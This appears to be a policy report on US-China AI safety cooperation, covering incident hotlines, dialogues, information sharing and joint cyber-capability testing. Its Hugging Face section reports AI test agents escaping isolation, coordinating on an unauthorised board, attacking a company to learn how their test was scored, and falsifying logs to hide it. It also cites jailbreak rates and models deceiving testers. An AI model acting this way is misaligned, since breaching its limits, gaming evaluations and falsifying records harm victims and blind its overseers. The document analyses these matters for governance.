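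In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. Ruhl recommends a similar agreement for AI, which could use either a new line or the existing ones between Washington and Beijing. The publicly known lines are a hotline between the capitals, dating from 1998, and a military telephone link, dating from 2008.

China has often been slow to answer American calls during crises. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. For hours, American diplomats could not get Chinese officials to take their calls. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the military link in February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United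 States, but the Chinese side did not connect him. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation, because it had shot the balloon down.

The military link has worked at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack before the presidential election, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the link to reassure them. Ruhl cautions that most such calls are secret, so the public record may overstate how often they fail. But Milley was offering something that Beijing wanted to hear, whereas in 2001 and 2023 Beijing was angry and may also have needed time to decide what to say. An AI incident that harmed China would probably produce the same anger, and one that began in China might produce the same delay.

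This would be less of a problem for a written notice than for a phone call like Austin's, which needed someone to pick up. If Washington sent a list of the internet addresses an agent was attacking from, Chinese engineers could block them even if their government refused to reply. Silence would still be a problem when the sender needed information back, such as whether the agent had spread. The most useful rule might therefore require each office only to confirm receipt within minutes, leaving any further reply until its leaders are ready.

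### A standing dialogue behind the line

A line that officials use only in emergencies connects people who have never worked together. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a 2026 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, would put a permanent body behind it. It would have four tasks:

- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
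- share information about risks, incidents and domestic rules as a matter of routine;
- set the procedure for notifying the other side of an incident;
- consult after each incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which the two governments would introduce in phases. Technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both civilian and military, would take part. Incidents with military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that strays towards a foreign ship, would stay with the existing defence channels. This division is sensible because naval officers already have procedures for a stray vessel and no particular skill in tracing a software agent. But it would need a rule for cases that fall on both sides, such as a civilian agent that strays into a military network.

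Godek and Elmgren take their format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that such dialogues last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The agreement's history partly supports this. It did not prevent the collision of 2001, but the two sides met under it that September to discuss how to avoid another. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not return until April 2024. A dialogue like this can evidently resume after a political crisis, but it could not have helped with an accident during the 20 months it was suspended.

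An AI channel would be safer if the line were legally separate from the meetings, so that a government could leave the meetings in protest and still receive notices. Neither government has promised this legal separation.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July 2026, thought even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase. They preferred regular exchanges between technical experts, without negotiations, and perhaps a promise to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened. The September agreement has since gone further on paper. Their caution about red lines may still be right, but some negotiation is unavoidable because such a promise leaves each side to decide what is urgent. Agreed definitions, which are Godek and Elmgren's first task, would turn the promise into a duty.

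### If the victim had been a Chinese hospital network

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. According to VOA, they also falsified logs to hide what they had done.

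The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days later.

Suppose that the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital group instead, on the same dates, and that its records and booking systems had failed. In this invented case, each party might have known the following:

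| July 2026 | The hospital and Beijing | OpenAI | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The systems fail, and the hospital reports an intrusion within hours | Believes that its test is isolated | Knows nothing |
| 16 | Investigators trace part of the attack to servers in the United States | Has not connected the attack with its test | Hears of it from the news or from Beijing |
| 20 | Officials have suspected an American operation for days | Finds that its agents were probably responsible | Finds out if OpenAI decides to tell it |

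For nine days, only the Chinese government has any evidence, and that evidence points to the United States. Hundreds of coordinated intruders would look more like a state operation than an accident. A channel that carried only notices about a country's own models, as Bessent described it, would go unused for those nine days because Washington would have nothing to send.

The remedy is to let the affected country ask the other about an incident. On 12 July Beijing could send Washington the times of the intrusion and some of the addresses involved, and ask whether it knew of a system that might be responsible. American officials would need to call only a handful of companies, since few can run hundreds of such agents at once. If each company were required to check its current tests, OpenAI might find the cause in a day or two. But Beijing's question would reveal how well it could trace an attack.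 It might accept that if the target were a hospital, but probably not if it were a weapons laboratory.

Washington's first message would have to go out before anyone knew the cause. The nuclear accident convention allows for this, since a government may report an "assumed or established" cause and must add to its report later. A first notice about the hospital could contain:

- when the activity began and which American company's systems may be involved;
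- the addresses and accounts that the agents are using, so that the hospital can block them;
- what the company has shut down, and whether any agents may still be running;
- a statement that no part of the American government ordered the attack, if officials have been able to confirm it;
- what is still unknown, and the hour of the next message.

The fourth item, an assurance that no deliberate attack is under way, is the one Beijing would most want and be least able to check. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would give the other that assurance. Even making the statement honestly would be hard, because an official at the Commerce Department would not normally know what American intelligence agencies were doing in Chinese networks, and those agencies would be reluctant to tell him.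 Unless the office has someone with the authority to ask them, it should leave the item out, because one false denial would make Beijing doubt every later message.

Beijing could check other parts of the notice. If Washington said the company would shut down its agents at noon, Chinese engineers could see whether the attack stopped then. If it did, that would prove that Washington knew what was happening and wanted it to end, which is most of what Beijing would need to hold back from retaliating. The attack could still have been deliberate, since governments can call off their own operations.

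A government could try to use the channel as cover by launching an attack and then reporting it as an accident. But the notice would identify the attacker's country, which is usually the first thing an attacker wants to hide, and the addresses in it would help the victim defend itself. If the sender supplied useless addresses, the victim would discover that within minutes. The deception would work best if the victim stopped defending itself on receiving a notice, so the rules should state that a notice does not oblige anyone to do so. The more realistic danger is that, after others have exposed its operation, a government will claim it was a runaway test. The victim would then be no worse off than if the channel did not exist.

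A notice can also reveal sensitive information. If it explained how the agents got in, it might expose a software flaw that still existed in thousands of American hospitals. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The first notice can leave out the flaw, because addresses and accounts are enough to block the agents. The hospital's engineers might still work out the flaw from their own records, so it is safer to tell the software's maker at once and have it repair the flaw everywhere. The repair takes days, and both governments may be tempted to exploit the flaw in the meantime.

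Some incidents would leave no time for any of this. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai consider an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, which could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Jiang proposes a separate military hotline for such incidents and warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. The stakes would be high because, as Al-Sayed notes, American nuclear policy leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. A hotline might help leaders after the first minutes, but two automated systems already striking back at each other would continue while leaders tried to make contact.

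The channel is therefore best suited to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which unfold over days and whose cause is unclear. Its tractability is close to high, since both governments have accepted it and need only choose offices to run it. Verifiability is medium at best, because each country would notice serious damage on its own territory, but a laboratory could hide a near miss for years. Its impact is probably medium too, because a good notice could stop an attack from spreading or a government from retaliating, but would not prevent another agent from escaping. Congress could make the most valuable improvement without Beijing's consent by requiring companies to report an agent's escape within hours, which would give Washington information to send.

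## What could each side tell the other without giving away an advantage?

An incident channel is used only after something goes wrong. Much of the information that could prevent an accident has to reach the other country's developers earlier, including which dangers to test for, which safeguards fail, and which groups are trying to misuse models. But the same information can help a rival build stronger models or find a weak point to attack. How serious this risk is depends on the kind of information.

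| Information | Who would send it | What the receiver gains | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy texts and standards | Regulators and standards bodies | It learns what the other side's companies must do, and what its officials mean by their terms | Very little, since most of the texts are public |
| Risk assessments | Government testing institutes and companies | It learns which dangers to look for, perhaps before its own models show them | It shows what its models can do |
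| Safety methods | Companies and researchers | It can make its own models safer | It may make the rival's models more capable too |
| Threat intelligence on non-state actors | Companies that catch misuse, through police or security agencies | It can block the same people at home | It reveals how it watches users and suspects |
| Facts about facilities and internal capabilities | Governments, and companies with unreleased models | It no longer has to assume the worst about secret progress | It gives away targets, and how far ahead or behind it is |

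Foreigners often misread policy texts, even when they are public. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan (2026) points out that China has spent four years building the world's most detailed AI rules. Developers must register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how the system runs, though he doesn't want Washington to copy it, since it began as a way to control information.

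The two countries already share risk assessments based on published research. Both were among the 30 countries that contributed to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in 2024. A private warning would be more useful but also more sensitive. If the United States told China that a certain kind of model could help design a pathogen, Chinese testers would know what to look for, but Chinese intelligence would also learn that such a model existed.

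Information about facilities is the hardest to share. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that states may keep AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them, or deny inspectors access to secret research programmes. A government might disclose such information as part of a limit that also binds its rival, but it has little reason to volunteer it in talks.

### Three tests for sharing

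Bucknall and colleagues suggest asking, before the two sides start work, whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

A leading country may fear safety research that speeds up everyone's AI development, and also research that helps its rival catch up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers like the ones rated highly, is a safety technique that also improved performance. Testers can give away an advantage too. To find out the worst a model can do, they need techniques for drawing out its best performance, and one of these, telling the model to think step by step, also improved results on many ordinary tasks.

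Sensitive information can leak even when nobody discusses how to build AI. For example, to estimate how badly an AI attack could damage a country's digital infrastructure, researchers might have to describe that infrastructure to the rival. A partner could also use computers lent for a joint project to do harm.

Bucknall and colleagues applied the tests to four areas of technical work and rated the risk in each:

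| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

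Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols the most suitable, without ruling out the other two. Verification research looks for ways to prove a claim about a system, such as how much compute a company used to train it. Proving the claim doesn't improve the system. The main worry is that one side might build in a secret weakness that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would counter this by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

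Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They mostly record what both sides already know. Countries have long agreed on standards for cryptography while keeping their own systems secret, and a standard for guarding parameters could work the same way. States sometimes bend standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give a Chinese example from telecommunications but consider such abuse the exception.

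Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has so many uses. A cluster of computers bought for safety research can also train a weapon's software. Evaluations carry a moderate risk of exposing secrets, since a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains a lot of knowledge about making one.

These ratings are expert judgements of risk only, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later work. That is a serious gap for anyone choosing what to share, because the safest topics may be the least useful. Two governments could compare tests for biased answers without endangering anything, but neither would learn whether the other's models could help a terrorist. If officials always picked the safest topic, they might never discuss the dangers that justified the talks.

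### The locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that kept a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone entered the right code. These locks would pass all three tests. They could not make a Soviet warhead more powerful, the early ones revealed nothing about the warhead, and knowing how they worked in general did not help anyone unlock an American one. A Soviet officer acting without orders could have destroyed an American city, so Washington gained from sharing the design even if Moscow gave nothing in return.

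In the 1990s, however, the United States declined to share the technology with China. American engineers had by then built the locks deep into the weapons, so fully explaining a modern lock would have revealed part of a warhead's design. That can't be the whole reason, since Washington could still have explained the simple locks of the 1960s. Distrust was also growing. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories broke down around the same time. An unauthorised Chinese launch would have been as terrible as a Soviet one, but the shared danger did not overcome those objections.

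Some AI safeguards resemble the early locks. A company could explain that it runs a separate program to watch each agent and cut its network connection when it strays from its task, and a Chinese developer could build the same thing without learning how the agent works. Other safeguards are more like the later locks. If a company trains its model to be honest, a useful explanation of how it does so will reveal some of its training methods. Safeguards that are easy to share now may become harder to share if more of them move inside the model, which is an argument for starting soon.

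The comparison with bomb locks is inexact in one respect, because a model that reliably does what its user intends is a better product and a better weapon, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

An exchange also needs topics that both sides recognise as problems. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such topics in documents written for each country's domestic audience. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations, which governments write for foreign audiences.

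Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each concerned. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of the evidence suggested different understandings. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often their labels matched, so another team might grade some topics differently.

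Overlap between the United States and China was strong on the risks that AI systems will be unreliable and that users won't know enough about how they work. The two countries also agreed on consulting many groups about AI and on using AI to improve safety, for example to spot cyber attacks. Overlap was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, and on testing models, registering them and hiring outside auditors. It was weak on privacy, liability, risk assessments and rules that make developers disclose information.

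The two sides overlap moderately on dangerous capabilities, but their tests can measure different things, so officials who swapped results without explaining the tests would misread each other. A Chinese state think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals but classified the subject as "content security", together with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the internet. A Chinese model could pass a content-security test by refusing to discuss poisons, yet fail a test of added capability if a patient user could get the same help by splitting the request into smaller questions.

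Siddiqui and colleagues suggest dividing the topics among different groups. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security and ways to stop non-state groups from stealing model parameters. Standards bodies would discuss the reliability of commercial products. Industry associations would work on labels for AI-generated content, and unofficial dialogues would try out newer ideas, such as rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

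Much of their American evidence is now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since rescinded. They also point out that agreement on a topic doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss.

Later evidence suggests that the two countries' views on the worst dangers have moved closer. GCSP's 2026 commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that the major powers are starting to agree about catastrophic risks even as their technology splits into rival blocs. It cites the frontier risk frameworks published in China and Treasury Secretary Bessent's promise in May to set up a protocol with Beijing on keeping advanced models from terrorists. These examples show that both sides now name similar dangers, but not that they share an understanding of how to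 test for them.

### Starting with criminals and terrorists

Bessent's protocol resembles a proposal from an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan argues for the proposal in an essay to which one American and two Chinese participants replied. He says that both governments want to stop terrorists and criminals, and that neither has to slow its own AI development to do so.

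Chan proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse to do in cyber operations, chemistry and biology. Without them, a would-be attacker can choose whichever country's model is less strict, which he calls "safety arbitrage". *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

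Chan also wants the two countries to share what they know about people who have tried to misuse models: what they asked for, how the model answered, how they behaved, what they probably wanted and who they may be. He proposes an emergency line for cases in which a group disguises an attack as the work of the other country.

Suppose an American company catches a group using its model to plan an attack on water treatment plants and closes the group's accounts. The group then moves to a Chinese company's online service. If American officials shared the pattern of the group's requests, the Chinese company could search its records for that pattern and close the new accounts too. The officials could leave out names and how the American company caught the group, and the warning would still be useful. But like an incident notice, it would be of little use against a group running a downloaded model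 on its own machines.

Sharing patterns of misuse before the names of suspects would avoid some disputes. The two governments don't agree on who counts as a terrorist, and Beijing could use the exchange to ask about exiles or activists whom American law protects. American officials might suspect that a hacking group Beijing called criminal was working for the Chinese state. Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, though only to a limited degree.

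The replies to Chan are friendly but identify several weaknesses. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings points out that laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes nuclear weapons easier to control, and that nobody has managed to design a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He doubts that sharing information will be enough unless the major powers stop turning advanced technology against each other. Qi Haotian, from the Chinese side, observes that companies, researchers and open-source tools connect states with non-state groups, so governments can't deal with one and ignore the other. He also insists that safety measures not hold back poorer countries' development.

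Zheng Lefeng, also from the Chinese side, argues that an agreement between only two countries would not be enough. Nuclear non-proliferation worked partly because governments could control rare materials, whereas AI models are cheap and easy to copy. If only the United States and China tightened their rules, an attacker could use a model from a third country. This is a good reason to bring in other countries later, but not a strong reason for the United States and China to wait, because they still have most of the strongest models.

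### Safety work in parallel

A model can also escape its developer's control, so non-state actors are only part of the problem. Sheehan proposes a broader approach called "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two countries would talk to help each other get better at this and to see what the other is doing.

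He thinks the most valuable thing to exchange would be ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control. He admits that knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it. His rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should want even an adversary to adopt it. When direct technical exchange seems too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

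The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure either percentage. Two per cent may also be more than it sounds, since it would close most of the 2.7% gap that Stanford's AI Index found between the two countries' best models. Sheehan's figures are only an illustration, but an American official approving a transfer would make that comparison.

Sheehan hopes each side will gain confidence in how well the other understands the technology, though he does not expect either to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, American officials can ask how, and will usually be able to tell from the answer whether anyone has thought about it. Without such contact, he warns, each government will assume the other is sacrificing safety to win the race, and may do the same.

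This kind of evidence can mislead. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegates may have understood the danger of runaway AI better than they let on. Delegates can pretend to be ignorant when bargaining, and capable ones may have no influence over the companies they describe. Sheehan would therefore keep chips out of the talks. If Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for looser export controls, he writes, the Americans should walk away.

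MacCarthy and Schonander adopt his framework and add a short list of topics: cyber attacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They also say that Washington should not use the talks to press China to give up open-weight models, and that Beijing should not expect access to restricted American ones. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and none of the about 150 organisations it has helped to defend themselves with Mythos is Chinese.

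Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more from the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as hoping for agreements that would constrain China's AI development to some extent and America's modestly. Whether such agreements are needed depends on how much a safeguard burdens the company adopting it. A company will probably adopt an easy safeguard once it has heard of it, so parallel work is enough in that case. But if a safeguard means delaying a profitable model by six months, each side has reason to wait for the other to go first, and information alone won't change that. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough and would treat binding agreements as a bonus.

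### What unofficial talks can do

Much of this thinking comes from Track 2 talks, which are between experts who don't represent their governments. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and security began in October 2019. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) says the dialogue has held 14 rounds and produced project reports from each side and three reports on AI terminology. Members of both delegations have also written together about military AI in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

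Experts can explore ideas that officials could not mention without seeming to make an offer. They can also write down information that is safe for both countries to know. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), a group of Americans and Chinese, assembled what they call a platform of unclassified knowledge so that people from both sides could discuss cyber threats to nuclear command systems without using secrets. Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. The two governments did not meet again on AI for more than two years after their Geneva meeting, but the Brookings-Tsinghua group kept working.

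Experts cannot make commitments on anyone else's behalf. They can't order a company to hand over its records of misuse, and they can't share the secret assessments that would be most valuable. The other side also may not know whether a participant who sounds flexible is speaking only for himself, or whether one who sounds rigid is repeating instructions.

There is little evidence that such talks change official positions. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for Geneva, but they don't explain how, and Brookings has published their work. Even if they are right, the Geneva meeting failed. Chan's proposals resemble what the governments did in 2026, which is more suggestive of influence. Bessent spoke of a protocol on non-state actors a few months after the essays appeared, and the September agreement included an incident channel. However,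 Mythos had alarmed both governments by then, and Xi had reportedly shown interest in an emergency line as early as 2023. The experts may have influenced officials, or both may have reacted to the same events.

An official text that used the experts' terms would be better evidence. The September statements define no terms, although the dialogue had already produced its reports on terminology. The official talks could still use those reports. In a commentary on the renewed dialogue, CISS suggests sorting its agenda by the International AI Safety Report's categories, which are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society as a whole. Experts from both countries have contributed to that series of reports, so neither government would have to accept the other's list.

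Tractability is high for policy texts and published assessments, because the two governments have already agreed to discuss AI risks and would give nothing up by sharing these. It is medium for safety methods and threat intelligence, which neither has ruled out sharing, and low for facts about military facilities or unreleased models. Verifiability is mostly low because neither side can tell what the other has held back, though an engineer can test whether a shared safety method works. Impact would be low if the two sides exchanged only public documents, and medium if they also shared working safeguards and warnings about particular attackers.

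## Could the two countries test AI models together?

When governments only exchange information, each has to trust most of what the other says about its models. If both tested models using shared methods, each could check some of those claims. Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing practices, the least demanding of four forms joint testing could take.

| Form | What the two sides do | Access to models | Staff | Trust |
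|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods | Explain how they design, run and score tests | None | A few specialists and interpreters | That the other won't use the talks to learn how to build the ability under test |
| Parallel testing | Run the same tests on their own models and compare results | Each to its own country's models | A testing team in each country | That the other tried hard and reported its scores honestly |
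| Cross-testing | Test each other's released models | A downloaded copy, or an account with the developer | A testing team, with its own computers for a downloaded copy | Very little for a downloaded copy; with an account, that the testers won't misuse the model and that the developer supplies the version it sells |
| Joint examination | Examine an unreleased model together in a secure place | Supervised use of a secret model | Engineers from both countries, company staff and guards | That the visitors steal nothing and the hosts show them the real model |

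The difficulty rises unevenly down the table. An American team can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, but parallel testing needs an agreement.

### Who would do the testing

The American partner would probably be the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It can't compel companies to do anything, and developers give it access under voluntary agreements. Its staff have completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to its parent standards agency, NIST.

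NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems and pursuing American dominance in international standards among the center's tasks, but not working with China. CAISSI employs only American citizens, and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

The most sensitive American tests belong to another agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In June 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber skills by 1 August, with the NSA in a leading role (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no power to license models (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Its secrecy matters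 more for joint testing, because CAISI may soon be unable to show a Chinese partner the best American cyber tests.

China has no single counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association comes closest in name. Chinese research institutes founded it in 2025 to engage with foreign AI safety institutes, but it is a network and can't make a company hand over a model. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has more of the necessary expertise. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to Anthropic's. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that advises on AI safety, has worked with the laboratory on managing frontier risks. Concordia could help organise a joint test, but it has no official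 authority either.

That authority lies with regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration. A national standards committee under its supervision published a new version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, the Arabic news site Arab48 reported. The framework warns that models may deceive their testers and hide what they can do, so Chinese standards writers and American testers now share at least one technical concern. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a separate state-led project to create a standard safety test for problems such as data leaks and invented answers. That project is less relevant to catastrophic risk.

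A serious Chinese team would therefore need the laboratory's engineers and a regulator's mandate, and Beijing has not announced any plan to combine them.

### What each side has already tested

Most of the public evidence comes from American tests of Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and the summer of 2026. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that in the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models.

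The language used in a test can also change the result. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A US team testing in English and a Chinese team testing in Chinese could therefore report opposite findings about the same model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) showed that the model's refusals depended heavily on how a request was framed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

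UK AISI and CAISI published the latest government results, which cover Kimi K3, on 23 July. Their first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model earns points for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to taking control of it. The second test was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

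| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Steps completed out of 32, on average | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published their findings four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the model's weights, and neither had the power to delay the release. Moonshot AI has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Ahmed describes as the leading Chinese model in late November, so the results no longer apply to China's best model.

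There is much less evidence from the Chinese side. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have both published tests of American models alongside Chinese ones, but only of models open to the public. Chinese companies also disclose little about their own models. According to Arab48, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 models from nine Chinese companies. It found them for 31, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by the day of release. SemiAnalysis cautions that companies may test without publishing. An agreement on parallel testing would give them a reason to share any results they already have.

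Governments have tested models jointly, but without China. The United States and nine other governments, but not China, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams led tests of the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and explored how small differences in method affected the results.

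Beijing also has reason to be wary of joint testing, because a Chinese company that took part could be supplying evidence for its own exclusion from the American market. An article in Just Security argues that Washington should use test results as grounds for barring American companies from hosting some Chinese models, and that joint assessments with allies would make such restrictions harder to dismiss as protectionism. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". The two sides could agree to use shared results only for safety, but American officials could not promise that Congress would respect the agreement.

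### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, so the developer, Z.ai, could not watch the tests or alter the model while they ran. A Chinese team testing a closed American model would have to send every question to the developer's servers, where the company could read the questions, block the answers or close the team's account.

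The team might not get an account, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. Anthropic also turned down a Chinese think tank that asked to use Mythos.

Even with an account, Chinese testers would get less informative results than CAISI does. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. If a public version, which has those safeguards on, failed to write an attack, a Chinese tester could not be sure whether the model was unable to write it or a filter had blocked it.

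Washington therefore needs no agreement to test released Chinese models, but Beijing can't properly test the strongest American ones without help. A neutral tester, such as an institute in Singapore, could run Chinese tests on an American model and return only the scores. The Chinese testers wouldn't get access to the model, but they would have to show their tests to a third country. The American company could also read the tests, unless it let the institute run the model on the institute's own machines.

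The American advantage depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese models, and that openness has become a geopolitical position for Beijing. A major security incident could change that, and China's conduct during COVID-19 suggests that it would cut off access rather than share what had happened. Washington would then lose access when it most needed to examine a Chinese model. This gives Washington some reason to negotiate mutual access now, while it can still test Chinese models if the talks fail.

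An unreleased model would be far harder to share. The developer would have to keep it on computers with no outside connection. Visitors would bring tasks that both sides had approved and leave with only the scores. The hosts could still present a weakened model, and the visitors' tasks would reveal which dangers their government worried about.

Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, said in July that Washington needed dialogue to understand China's vulnerabilities and even how to exploit them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A Chinese security agency would object to a joint examination because the United States could use it for the same purpose. If the two sides ever wanted to try one, they could rehearse with an old model that neither cared about protecting.

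### A shared test for cyber attacks

Suppose CAISSI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted to know whether a model could break into a company network without human help. They could agree to each build a simulated network of about 20 computers that takes 32 steps to capture, and to give each model ten attempts with a fixed computing budget. They might treat a model as a concern if it succeeded at least three times. Kimi K3 would fall below this hypothetical threshold, since it completed the British and American network once in ten attempts, while the two best American models would exceed it, having completed the network six and seven times.

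Ten attempts are too few for a firm verdict. A model with a true success rate of 40% would, by chance, get fewer than three successes in about 17% of such tests. With 50 attempts and a threshold of 15 successes, it would fall short in about 5%. The number of attempts is therefore worth negotiating.

| Part of the test | Safe to exchange? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol: attempts, budget, tools and human help | Yes | It describes the conditions of the test but not how to attack anything |
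| Scoring: what counts as progress | Yes, in general terms | Broad stages are widely known, but a detailed marking scheme could describe a route into the network |
| Pass mark | Yes | It shows how much risk a government tolerates, but helps no attacker |
| Overall score | Yes for a released model | For an unreleased one, it reveals how far ahead the developer is |
| Tasks: the software flaws and the network | Only if the flaws are public and repaired | Otherwise they show attackers where to strike |
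| Prompts and supporting software | No | They can make any model a better attacker |
| Successful outputs | No | They are working attacks |

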